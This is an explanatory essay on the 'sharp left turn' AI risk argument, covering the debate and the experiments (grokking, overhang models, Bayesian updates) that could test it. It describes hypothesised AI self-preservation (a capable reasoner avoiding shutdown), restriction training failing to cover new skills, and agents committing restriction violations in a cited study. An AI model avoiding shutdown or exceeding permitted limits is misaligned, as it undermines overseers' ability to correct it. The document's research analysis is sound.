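# Narrow Skill Jumps and General Capability Gains in Experiments on the Sharp Left Turn

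## What the sharp left turn says about general capability

The sharp left turn is a predicted event in which an AI system becomes competent in many fields far from anything in its training, and the methods that had kept its behaviour in line with its developers' wishes stop working at about the same time. The name comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, who set out the idea in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). In this debate, a system's capabilities are what it can do, and its alignment is how well the things it tries to do match what its developers intended.

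Researchers who want to study a sharp left turn before it happens have to build smaller analogue experiments, and most of those available show sudden improvement on a single task. How closely such an improvement resembles a sharp left turn depends on what is predicted about general capability.

Developers train a language model by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model's billions of numerical weights to reduce its errors. The base model in an experiment is the model before the training whose effect is being measured. Fine-tuning on examples continues an existing model's training on a smaller set of worked inputs and outputs, so that it learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring rule grades its attempts, and the training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with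 a scoring rule. A domain is a family of tasks that share knowledge and methods, such as competition mathematics or travel planning. Transfer is improvement in one task or domain that comes from training on another.

### Soares's argument

Soares expects that some team will eventually have a system that generalizes well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that can threaten the whole world more or less alone. He doesn't expect the team to have trained it for its most impressive feats. He points to human evolution as evidence. Natural selection never selected humans for rocket engineering, but they reached the Moon with brains that had evolved for other things, while chimpanzees did nothing comparable. The highest airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity achieved by any animal all rose sharply with the arrival of humans.

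His worry about alignment comes from the same history. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism passes on directly and through relatives. Apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good, and in their environment this served fitness well enough. Humans later became able to reason about fitness explicitly, but they did not start to pursue it, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

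Soares argues that ability carries over to new conditions, while goals don't, because good reasoning is an attractor, a state toward which a system moves from many different starting points. Very different training environments teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because those lessons share a simple logical structure. But the attractor doesn't determine what the system is reasoning for, and no comparable force pushes its goals toward human preferences. A capable reasoner also has grounds to avoid shutdown whatever its goal is, so better reasoning works directly against any trained habit of accepting shutdown.

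He illustrates this with an invented company, OpenMind, which trains its systems in video games and simulations to follow objectives stated in English, to let certain characters remove them from the game, to refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft and to answer moral dilemmas correctly. The training goes well, and then one system goes through the sharp left turn. Training had corrected a flaw in its reasoning, a habit of convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely. That correction still holds in the new conditions, but the training to accept shutdown does not.

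The prediction is hard to test because, on this story, good alignment scores before the turn are little evidence against it. Soares accepts this. He writes that a language model's skill at moral questions is not much evidence either way, and that people have already seen most of the advance evidence he expects to get. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could systems that pass certain thresholds of capability without any turn, though he can't specify those thresholds in advance.

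The sharp left turn is often misread as recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself and the improved version does so again. Soares explains in a footnote that this could be one route to a sharp left turn, but he means "intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous". Humans have surpassed the other animals without being able to rewrite their own minds. An analogue experiment therefore needs a model with something that deserves to be called generality, even if the model can't improve itself.

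*Sharp Left Turn*, a later review of his post, says that readers reduce the idea to the observation that capabilities generalize better than alignment, and miss the mechanism. In the review's account, a network early in reinforcement learning is a loose collection of heuristics that together roughly pursue some goals. A more coherent, goal-directed solution would score better, so gradient descent moves the network toward one. But many coherent solutions with different goals would score equally well, and the loose collection stored its goals in a different form, so nothing in the training favours a successor that keeps them. The change might be gradual, or it might resemble grokking, the delayed and sudden learning that small networks sometimes show. The reviewer admits to not having worked on the problem, and no experiment in the review supports this hypothesis about training.

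### Five claims, two of them about breadth

A more testable version came a few weeks after the original, when Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, broke the prediction into separate claims:

- **Claim 1.** Capabilities generalize far. Some AI system performs impressively, and it also performs well in new domains for which nobody optimized it, with no domain-specific tuning.
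- **Claim 1a (optional).** Capabilities in the different domains all generalize at the same time.
- **Claim 1b (optional).** They do so in an abrupt phase transition and not continuously.
- **Claim 2.** Alignment techniques that worked before fail during this transition, and qualitatively different ones are necessary.
- **Claim 3.** Humans can't prevent the transition or align the system as it happens, either because it goes too fast for them to notice or because they notice and make no progress in time.

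Claims 1 and 1a are about breadth. Claim 1 concerns how many domains improve, and claim 1a concerns whether they improve together. Claim 1b is about speed. The two optional claims, 1a and 1b, make the threat worse, but the threat model does not depend on them.

Invented numbers show how far breadth and speed can come apart. Take a model whose developers train it only on programming and test it on contract law, chemistry, logistics and negotiation. Suppose that over eighteen months all four scores climb steadily from 20 to 70 per cent. Claims 1 and 1a then look good for this model, and claim 1b looks false. Now suppose instead that the chemistry score goes from 20 to 70 per cent in a week while the other three stay where they were. The second case is the more dramatic one to watch, and it isn't an instance of claim 1b either, because that claim is about *far* generalization happening abruptly.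 (The mechanism that Krakovna and colleagues propose for 1b has the same breadth built in: abilities in many domains wait on one missing skill, and then the system acquires it.)

The threat depends on broad capability gains because, as Krakovna and colleagues argue under claim 1, nobody is going to train an AI system directly to disempower humanity. If a system turns out to be good at that, the ability must have come from training on other things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made a related point in *AGI Ruin* (June 2022). A million failed attempts at building nanotechnology would be too expensive, so a system that succeeds at it must have learned how from cheaper and safer tasks. The system's alignment must also carry over from those tasks to the dangerous ones, since developers can't train on situations in which a mistake would kill them.

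Breadth of capability makes the system dangerous and also puts it in situations that its alignment training never covered. This may be why milder versions of the threat still include breadth. One of the people who wrote the breakdown later judged that a more widely held account of AI risk needs claims 1 and 3, probably with a weakened claim 2, but doesn't need 1a or 1b.

### Is there a core of general intelligence?

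Claim 1 could be true simply because a system learned many domains one after another, each for a separate reason. The people who coined the term "sharp left turn" expected something different because of their view of what intelligence is.

It is not disputed that humans learn an enormous variety of domains for which they have no instinct. *General intelligence*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, gives the example that a bee is born able to build hives and a beaver is born with an instinct for dams, while a human can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Yudkowsky's explanation is that a relatively simple core structure makes complicated cognitive machines work, and that this is why general intelligence exists at all and not just a collection of special-purpose tricks. Optimization finds this core because a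 system with a wrong belief makes wrong predictions, a system with a faulty way of forming beliefs makes many of them, and training pushes against both. Goals do not get the same correction, because a goal that fits the training cases and goes badly wrong elsewhere produces no error for training to act on.

In a September 2021 conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky used the example of red and blue cars. One could perhaps build a system that refuses to drive blue cars, but nobody can build one that drives red cars very well and lacks the underlying ability to drive blue ones, because the two problems have too much in common. He thinks many tasks that look unrelated overlap in the same way. Humans, for example, can design cars even though they have no "Car Design Cortex" comparable to their visual cortex.

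The reason to expect a broad threshold is that if very different tasks draw on the same machinery, a system that acquires it should improve at all of them at roughly the same time. *AGI Ruin* adds that such a fast gain may simultaneously break many of the conditions that alignment depends on.

Thane Ruthenis gave the starkest version of the idea in *A case for the least forgiving take on alignment* (2023), which treats general intelligence as a binary property, like Turing-completeness. A set of rules for manipulating data is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation. The threshold is low, but a system that falls slightly short of it is much more limited, and there is no higher level beyond it. Ruthenis argues that minds have a similar threshold, above which they can model any environment, however abstract, and use that model to plan.

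The analogy establishes that all-or-nothing capabilities exist. It doesn't establish that intelligence is one of them, and readers of the essay pressed this point in the comments. One noted that engineers built Turing-complete computers decades ago and have combined them with planning algorithms in many ways since, without getting general intelligence out of it. Another found it strange to rate GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, at zero on a scale of generality, and offered a different picture, the sum of a geometric series:

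$$a + ar + ar^2 + \dots = \frac{a}{1-r}$$

The sum is 2a at r = 0.5, 5a at 0.8 and 10a at 0.9, and it grows without limit at r = 1. Steady increases in r raise the sum substantially before r reaches the threshold at 1. On this picture, systems below the threshold already have a good deal of generality, which would be impossible if generality were a binary property.

Ngo doubted the idea of a core. People once considered chess a pinnacle of human reasoning, but it was mastered by an algorithm that is useless for nearly everything else. Go, StarCraft, Dota and protein folding followed, each mastered by a system that did not generalize beyond its task. He expected this pattern to continue past the point where AI is superhuman at proving theorems, programming and much scientific research. Yudkowsky replied that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before any catastrophe,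 but that designing nanomachinery was a different order of problem. Elsewhere, he allowed that a system might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach by combining a vast store of shallow patterns with very deep search, without ever understanding mathematics as deeply as people do.

Both men accepted that an AI could prove a famous theorem without having general intelligence, so such a proof wouldn't show which of them is right. Even a great feat in one domain is weak evidence about a core. Even the LessWrong entry, which favors the idea of a core, acknowledges that superhuman Go didn't require general AI. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, states more broadly that excellent performance on one type of task doesn't warrant assumptions about capacities outside it.

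MIRI's more recent writing relies less on the idea of a single core. *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, a supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that it does, and that the skills overlap substantially. It attributes the danger to AI systems getting better at an ever-wider range of skills and eventually surpassing humans at some very important ones. This claim is easier to defend than a single core, but it predicts less, because the range of skills can widen without all of them improving at the same moment.

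### What the human case can support

The argument so far rests almost entirely on one example, human evolution. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that this example has no bearing on AI. He accepts that humans went through something like a sharp left turn, but attributes it to a peculiar bottleneck.

Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, because only the genome passes to the next generation, and evolution changes it slowly. Pope roughly estimates that, at two updates a second over a twenty-year generation, one brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in the time evolution takes a single step. Culture let people pass on some of what they learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 gets through, culture accumulates knowledge on the order of 100,000 times faster than genes do. This speedup came from keeping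 learning that used to be lost, and it didn't require brains to suddenly become more general.

AI developers put most of their computation into one large training run and carry their knowledge forward from model to model, so they don't waste computation on that scale. Pope writes that to recreate the human sharp left turn by the same mechanism, a developer would have to build a learning process inside the main one, give it billions of times more optimization power than the main process has, leave human values out of its objective and let it run without supervision. No sensible developer would do this, even one who cared only about capability.

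Most of this concerns speed. Pope also makes an argument about breadth, which gets less attention but matters more for designing experiments. He says human competence spread across many domains because people kept enlarging their own "training data", above all through science. On this account, evolution gives no reason to expect "sudden jumps in generality without corresponding extensions of the training data". When a model improves in several domains at once, an experimenter can first check whether its new training data covered them. If it did, the gain fits Pope's account and can be explained without a core of general capability.

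Ngo had reached a similar view of the gap between humans and chimpanzees by a different argument. He thinks a major change in the underlying algorithm is unlikely, because human and chimpanzee brains are very similar and the lineages separated recently. He attributes the gap to bigger brains, a rich cultural environment, and a set of small adaptations for attention and mimicry that make humans good at learning from each other. AI systems train on the products of human culture from the start, so he expects later systems to get no large gain from culture.

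These objections remove a reason to believe in a sharp left turn, but they don't show that none will occur. Pope himself thinks AI systems could cause a fast takeoff in two other ways, by doing AI research or by seeking out new training data for themselves. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human case and easier to study by experiment.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy for training an AI, but thinks Pope has explained only part of what happened. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), he names three things knowledge needs to grow: the generation and transmission of ideas, the selection of the better ones, and open-ended accumulation, in which new ideas build on those that survived. Pope's account of culture covers the first, where language models already resemble humans. But a group of mathematicians locked in a building for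 a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics without being given any new data, because they can tell which of their ideas hold together and keep building on those.

AI systems can do the same where there is an external check on their results. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, had a chess simulator that determined who had won, and a system that writes formal proofs has a proof checker. Law, military strategy and running a business have no such check, but human discernment still works in those fields, if imperfectly. Byrnes expects some future AI to acquire discernment that works in any domain. In his version of the sharp left turn, this is the source of breadth, because a procedure for working things out isn't tied to one subject. The scientific method, for example, served seventeenth-century physics and also serves biotechnology.

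He replaces evolution with a fictional designer called Ev, who writes the human brain's learning algorithm and innate drives. She tests her humans in the Africa of 100,000 years ago, finds that their behavior serves their genetic fitness, and leaves. When she returns, she finds ice cream, contraception and video games. Her humans have the same brains as before, but they have invented options that her tests never contained, and their drives lead them to choose some odd ones. Ev stands for the programmers, and a human lifetime of learning stands for the training of an AI, so the comparison no longer includes the gap in optimization power that Pope objected to.

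Ev also stayed away for 100,000 years, whereas AI developers can watch their systems much more closely, which Byrnes calls an important point. He also takes seriously the opposite thesis, defended by Pope and the researcher Beren Millidge, that alignment generalizes *further* than capabilities. People usually find it easier to say what they want than to bring it about. Someone who doesn't know how to make a super-plague can still firmly oppose making one, and an AI that learned human preferences could apply them to things that nobody yet knows how to do. Byrnes doubts whether such a motivation would last in a system that keeps revising its own ideas and options. He leans pessimistic, but says that the arguments on both sides remain untested because the transition has not happened yet.

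Byrnes's version keeps claim 1 and loosens claim 1b. He would bet on a transition more gradual than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years long. To detect the ability he has in mind, an experimenter would have to measure whether a system that keeps running and learning improves over time, in fields with no outside judge and without anyone supplying new data. Test scores, in any number of domains, only show what a model can do when it is tested.

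## Which parts of the claim a narrow jump can test

Most experimenters have only test scores, often from a single task on which a model suddenly got better. Here, a jump means a gain in measured performance that is large relative to the small change in training, model size or input that produced it. The target task is the one the model was trained on, or the one where the jump first appeared. Whether a jump on the target task bears on the sharp left turn differs for claims 1, 1a, 1b and 2 in Krakovna and colleagues' breakdown, so the first step is to name the claim being tested.

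### One jump against four claims

In a hypothetical case, a team trains a model to read a simple cipher. For weeks the model decodes about 5 per cent of messages correctly. Then, within a day of further training, it decodes 95 per cent.

The cipher result comes closest to supporting claim 1b, the one about abruptness. It shows that abrupt learning occurs, as grokking in small networks already does. But claim 1b is about an abrupt gain across many domains, and the cipher gain is narrow. The result is useful for answering one objection to 1b, that a model's abilities must change in small steps because gradient descent changes the model in small steps.

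The cipher jump, however large, can't show the breadth that claim 1 requires, because the team trained the model on ciphers. To learn anything about breadth, the team needs held-out domains, meaning domains that the training under study did not optimize for and that the team uses only for testing.

Testing claim 1a requires at least two learning curves, because the claim is about simultaneous gains. The two sides expect different results on 1a. In a passage that *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* quotes, Pope argues that AI capability gains will be less general than the human ones, which spread across many domains at once. Someone who believes in a core of general intelligence expects broad gains from AI as well. The cipher result is compatible with both views.

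A jump on one task can provide somewhat more evidence about claim 2, if the team also tests the model's restrictions. Suppose the developers trained the model to refuse requests for burglary advice in English, but it now answers the same requests in cipher. The restriction has failed to cover a new skill, which is a small but real case of alignment lagging behind capability. This doesn't establish claim 2, which holds that the old techniques fail and that qualitatively different ones are necessary. To check whether the old technique fails, the team can give the model more refusal training of the same kind, in cipher. If the model refuses these requests after a few hundred examples, the old technique still works and the developers just hadn't applied it to the new skill.

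Gaps of this sort can also exist without a jump. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) compares two versions of an AI agent, both trained only on a task called Validation. One learned just to do the work, while the other also learned to respect limits on what it was permitted to do. On Validation, the safety-trained agent broke no restrictions in 48 attempts. On a different task, Allocation, the agent without safety training committed profitable violations in 45.2 per cent of 62 runs, and the safety-trained agent did so in 27.4 per cent, a reduction of about two-fifths.

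An experimenter who first tested restrictions after a jump, and found violations in 27 per cent of runs, might blame the jump for a gap that was already there. Running the same tests before the jump would reveal such a gap. That isn't possible in the cipher case, because the model couldn't read the requests before the jump. The experimenter can instead test another new skill that the model learned gradually. If the restriction fails to cover that skill too, abruptness isn't the cause.

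The table sets the four claims against three kinds of evidence that an experimenter might collect.

| Claim | Jump on one task | Many held-out domains, tested before and after training | Many held-out domains, tested throughout training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: capabilities generalize far | No evidence of breadth | Supports it if most domains improve | Supports it if most domains improve |
| 1a: all at the same time | No evidence | Can't separate simultaneous gains from gains one after another | Supports it if the gains coincide |
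| 1b: abruptly | Shows that abrupt learning occurs, in one domain | Can't separate abrupt gains from gradual ones | Supports it if the gains are both broad and abrupt |
| 2: alignment techniques fail | With restriction tests, can show that a restriction misses one new skill | With restriction tests, shows how many new domains the restriction misses | With restriction tests, also shows whether the failures began with the gains |

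### How much one jump should change a belief

Some invented numbers can illustrate how unequal these kinds of evidence are. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a broad threshold exists, a level of capability beyond which a system improves in many domains at once. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability after an observation, the revision depends on how probable the observation would be with and without such a threshold.

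Models show jumps on single tasks fairly often, whatever the truth about thresholds. Let the probability of seeing one be 0.95 if there is a broad threshold and 0.90 if there is not. Then:

$$P(\text{threshold} \mid \text{one jump}) = \frac{0.30 \times 0.95}{0.30 \times 0.95 + 0.70 \times 0.90} = \frac{0.285}{0.915} \approx 0.31$$

The belief moves from 30 per cent to 31. Now let the observation be a simultaneous jump in ten held-out domains, with a probability of 0.50 if there is a broad threshold and 0.05 if there is not:

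$$P(\text{threshold} \mid \text{ten jumps at once}) = \frac{0.30 \times 0.50}{0.30 \times 0.50 + 0.70 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.15}{0.185} \approx 0.81$$

This time the belief moves to 81 per cent, because the ten jumps are ten times as probable with a threshold as without one. For the single jump, the ratio is only about 1.06. A rise from 5 to 95 per cent on the target task is no better as evidence than a rise from 5 to 60 if each is about as likely with a threshold as without one.

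At a ratio of 1.06 each, it would take 43 independent narrow jumps to match the one broad result. The jumps wouldn't be independent, because researchers look for them on the kinds of task where they have found jumps before. This pushes the probability of finding another one toward 1 on both hypotheses.

If the ten held-out domains do not jump together in the broad test, the belief falls from 30 per cent to about 18 per cent.

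Someone who thinks narrow jumps are rare without a broad threshold might replace the 0.90 with 0.30. One jump would then raise their probability of a broad threshold from 30 to 58 per cent. But 0.30 is hard to defend, because small networks jump on single tasks without showing any general capability.

### When many domains wait on one skill

A jump in one skill would deserve far more weight if there were a capability overhang, the mechanism Krakovna and colleagues propose for claim 1b. In an overhang, a system keeps improving at many skills, but its success in many domains depends on a bottleneck skill that it lacks. When it acquires that skill, or receives an input that makes up for the lack, its existing abilities become much more effective.

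Their main example is situational awareness, in which the system comes to understand that it is an AI and how it is trained and deployed, and can use this knowledge in its plans. Another example is a better way of learning from low-quality data. They compare the effect to few-shot prompting, in which a few worked examples in the input bring out an ability the model already gained in training.

A simple model makes the idea precise. Let *b* be the model's success rate at the bottleneck skill, and let *k<sub>i</sub>* be its success rate at everything else that domain *i* requires. If a task needs both, and the two succeed or fail independently, the success rate in the domain is:

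$$s_i = k_i \times b$$

In an example with five domains, *k* is 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, for an average of 0.7. When *b* is 0.1, the success rates range from 9 per cent down to 5, with an average of 7. When *b* rises to 0.9, they range from 81 per cent down to 45, with an average of 63. The success rate jumps in all five domains at once because the model has learned one thing.

In this model, the earlier progress barely shows in the average score. If the average *k* had risen from 0.2 to 0.7 over the previous year while *b* stayed at 0.1, the average score would have risen only from 2 to 7 per cent.

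The model also predicts that every domain that depends on *b* should improve by the same factor, here nine. A domain in which *k* is only 0.05 goes from 0.5 per cent to 4.5 per cent. That gain is easy to miss on a test of a hundred questions, so a flat score doesn't prove that a domain is independent of the bottleneck.

An experiment by Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) gives some support for multiplying skills in this way. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, they trained diffusion models, which generate images, on pictures of objects that varied in shape, colour and size. They left some combinations out of the training data and tracked how well the models could produce them. The ability to produce a missing combination appeared suddenly, which they attribute to its dependence on the product of the separate abilities. A model that gets each of the three properties right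 half the time gets all three right 12.5 per cent of the time, and at 90 per cent each, this rises to 73 per cent. But their accuracy score is also a product of three probabilities, one for each property, so some of the suddenness comes from the scoring. They warn against applying the result directly to large generative models.

In language models, the product rule can fail badly. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tests it on models with up to 7 billion weights. The researchers kept the weights fixed and taught each skill as a soft prompt, a short block of learned numbers placed before the input. One skill, for example, moves the first digit of a string to the end, and another swaps neighbouring digits. If a model performs each of two skills correctly 90 per cent of the time, the product rule predicts 81 per cent for one followed by the other. When the models had to apply both skills in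 one call, average accuracy was at most 7.6 per cent in all seven combinations of model and task type. All 27 pairs of digit skills fell significantly below the product on every model they were tested on. But when the models applied the skills in two separate calls, with the output of the first used as input for the second, average accuracy was between 88 and 100 per cent.

Skills combined much more reliably with partners they had been trained alongside. The new digit skills had a median accuracy of 100 per cent when combined with older operations that had appeared next to them in training. The researchers also retrained skills alongside particular partners, and on two models these pairs then worked 98.0 and 95.3 per cent of the time. When they replaced each partner with a separately learned block for the same operation, accuracy fell to 12.7 and 0.5 per cent, although every replacement scored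 at least 90 per cent by itself.

These experiments used small learned blocks on synthetic tasks, and a skill that a model learns through ordinary training of its weights may combine more easily. Still, the result is a good reason to measure performance in the dependent domains rather than only calculate what it should be. It is also a reason to test each domain twice, once asking for a direct answer and once letting the model write out intermediate results.

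### Looking for the bottleneck

An experimenter first needs a candidate for *b*. *STaD* (2026), short for Scaffolded Task Design, describes a way to find one by helping the model with one step of a problem at a time and seeing which help it needs. On a set of hard mathematics problems, translating the words of the problem into mathematics was a bottleneck roughly twice as often as any other skill. The bottleneck can differ between models. Unit conversion and calculating with durations held back three of the models tested on a benchmark of date and time arithmetic, but hardly affected a fourth.

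The same trick can make the overhang explanation testable. If the experimenter does the bottleneck step for the model, *b* is effectively 1, and the model's success rate in a domain is an estimate of *k* for that domain. An experimenter who measures *k* this way before training can predict the model's score in each domain once *b* reaches 0.9, and then check the prediction.

Long-term memory is a broader candidate. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored models on ten abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence. GPT-5 got 57 per cent overall, up from 27 for GPT-4, but both models got zero for storing new long-term memories. The overall score is a sum in which each ability is worth ten points. In the product model, by contrast, a zero for the bottleneck skill means a zero in every domain that depends on it. A model that suddenly became able to remember past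 weeks would gain at most ten points on the sum, but it might improve a great deal at any job that requires building on last month's work. Krakovna and colleagues mention a related route to broad capability, in which developers give a system access to memory and its accumulated knowledge eventually reaches a critical point.

### Reliability as the shared skill

Reliability on single steps is a more ordinary bottleneck, and nearly every long task depends on it. The AI newsletter Interconnects gives the example of chip manufacturing, which can take a thousand steps in a row. If each step is 99.9 per cent reliable, about 37 per cent of the chips are usable (0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.368). At 99.99 per cent, about 90 per cent are. The newsletter points out that, for a language model, such an improvement can make a test that looked impossible look solved.

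Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general formula. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the number of steps *H* that it can complete with an overall success rate of *s* is:

$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

With *s* at 0.5, this gives about 690 steps for *p* = 0.999 and about 6,900 for *p* = 0.9999. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) likewise states that the length of task a model can manage is roughly inversely proportional to its error rate per step.

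What this does to a set of scores depends heavily on how long the tasks are.

| Steps in the task | Success at 99.9% per step | Success at 99.99% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 36.8% |

Suppose a model's reliability improves by this amount in ten domains at once. If the test tasks in all ten run to about 1,000 steps, the experimenter sees ten simultaneous jumps. If half the domains have ten-step tasks, the experimenter sees five jumps and five flat lines, although the same improvement reached all ten. A test of claim 1a should therefore use tasks of similar length in every domain, or at least report the lengths. (Whether better reliability deserves to be called general intelligence is another matter. Claim 1a asks only whether the gains come together.)

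The formula assumes that reliability stays constant through a task, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues know that these assumptions are too simple, and tested how models behave in practice. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then showed them words one at a time and asked for a running total of the corresponding numbers. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. Yet the accuracy of even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. If reliability were constant, that drop would mean the model got only about 95 per cent of steps right. Instead, the models became more error-prone as the record of their earlier mistakes grew. Models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem, so the assumption of constant reliability fits them better.

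A reader's comment on the Interconnects article raises a point that matters more for the overhang, about why a model makes errors. A model that gets 1 per cent of steps wrong may be making random slips, failing at various hard steps for different reasons, or lacking the same ability each time. Only in the last case is there a single bottleneck skill that would fix all the errors once the model gained it. An experimenter can tell these cases apart by sorting the failed steps by kind.

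A narrow jump can be important evidence if the experimenter also measures performance in domains that might depend on the skill. By itself, a rise in *b* from 0.1 to 0.9 is consistent with fifty domains depending on the skill or with none. Telling these cases apart requires scores from domains that should improve if the skill is a bottleneck, and from a few that should not. How large the gains would have to be is a separate question.

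### Can anything count against the sharp left turn?

All this assumes that the theory makes predictions about systems that exist before the turn. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers none. They call a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems "functionally unfalsifiable", though they don't demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. They write that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. In their view, dismissing this because a friendly AI might have hidden motives is like suspecting a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office of planning to poison everybody. They consider this logically possible, but think nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

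Soares had asked himself the same question in 2022. He answered that he did not intend to ignore evidence, and that he was listing in advance some things he wouldn't count against his view, partly so that he could point back to the list later. The list includes good answers to moral questions. He writes that chimps learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this hardly makes an enhanced chimp more likely than an enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger drive once it understands genetic fitness. He expects AI systems to do better and better on measures of alignment before the turn, and expects this to give people a false sense of security.

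Some capability thresholds could change his mind, and he hopes to recognize them when he sees them. Full superintelligence without a sharp left turn would convince him, but too late to redirect his work. He admits that people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late, and calls this an inconvenient property of his model.

Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares always find their theory compatible with new evidence after the fact. Listing beforehand the observations that wouldn't count partly answers this complaint. But such a list is not a prediction, and neither is a threshold that its author can't describe until he sees it.

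The charge is also mostly about motives, and the capability claims are easier to test. The idea of a core predicts gains in many held-out domains together, and experimenters can look for those now. How much a negative result should lower a believer's confidence depends on how near the threshold they think the models are. In the invented example, a believer who gave a simultaneous jump a probability of 0.50 fell from 30 per cent to 18 when it failed to appear. Another believer might say that the models under test are probably far below the threshold, and give the jump a probability of only 0.10. That person falls only from 30 per cent to 29. But if the ten domains do jump together, this believer rises only to 46 per cent, compared with 81 for the first. An experimenter should ask for that probability before running the test, since afterwards it is easy to choose a convenient one.

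## Sudden learning in small models trained on algorithmic tasks

Grokking is a sudden jump in ability that takes little compute to produce, and researchers have analyzed it more thoroughly than most such jumps. A small network memorizes its training examples and for a long time does no better than chance on other examples. Then, as training continues on the same data, it starts to get nearly all of them right. Researchers have worked out what one such network learned, which shows quite precisely how general the new ability is.

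### Grokking step by step

A standard task is modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 113, 70 + 60 is 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add, so the whole task fits in one table. The experimenter trains the network on some of the entries and tests it on the rest.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, discovered the effect on tables of this kind. They trained each network on a random share of the equations and tested it on the rest. They replaced each number with an arbitrary symbol so the network couldn't use digits as a clue. In one run, on division modulo 97 with half the table for training, the network got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. It showed very little ability on the other half until about step 100,000 and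 took close to a million steps to master it.

The length of the delay depends on the data. On one task, when the training share was around 25 to 30 per cent of the table, taking away one more percentage point made the median wait 40 to 50 per cent longer. At that rate, five points less makes the wait five to eight times as long. With a large share of the table, training and test accuracy rise almost together and there is no grokking to see. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) therefore uses only 20 per cent of the table, or 1,882 pairs, to make sure the delay appears. So the experimenter partly chooses how dramatic the jump will be. (Some tables never yield at all. Power and colleagues' networks failed to generalize on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 even with 95 per cent of it.)

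### What the network learns

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on 30 per cent of the table for addition modulo 113. After it had generalized, they worked out its algorithm from its weights. The network turns addition into rotation:

1. It places each number on a circle, at an angle proportional to the number, and represents the position by a sine and a cosine. It does this on five circles at once, with different speeds of rotation *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
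2. It combines the sines and cosines of the two numbers to get those of their sum. The rule is the one from school trigonometry, cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.
3. It gives every possible answer *c* a score, which is approximately a weighted version of this sum:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

The sum wraps around automatically because a full turn of the circle leads back to the same point. For 70 + 60, each of the five cosines equals 1 at the right answer, 17, so with equal weights the score is 5. One circle would hardly be enough, because with *k* = 14 alone, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. With all five circles, 25 scores only about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

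Nanda and colleagues checked the explanation by deleting parts of the computation. The network got worse when they removed any one of the five rotation speeds, and slightly better when they removed everything else.

Because the researchers knew the finished algorithm, they could measure how much of it was present at each point in training. For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorized the answers. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes it built the rotation algorithm, while its test performance stayed flat. Test performance jumped only between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as weight decay removed the memorized answers. Weight decay constantly shrinks the weights toward zero during training, which favours solutions that need less total weight. Without it or something similar, their networks did not grok.

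Nanda and colleagues conclude that the network changes gradually during grokking. For claim 1b, this means that an abrupt change in test scores doesn't show an abrupt change inside the network, and someone tracking the right quantity would have seen the ability develop before the scores jumped. But their measures depend on the five speeds in the finished network, so finding them took hindsight, and they had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

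### One run is not enough

Most accounts of grokking rest on a few training runs. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) used a transformer with 11,856 weights, small enough to train hundreds of times. Between runs, Ootani changed the seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the training examples. He counted how often the network grokked, meaning that it reached at least 70 per cent accuracy on inputs it had not trained on.

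How often the network grokked depended heavily on how much of the table it saw. For *ab* + *cd* modulo 10, which has 10,000 possible inputs, none of five runs grokked with 10 per cent of them, three did with 20 per cent, and all five did with 40 per cent. All ten runs of an earlier test had failed because the network saw only about 8 per cent of the inputs, although the failures had looked like a limit on what so small a network could learn.

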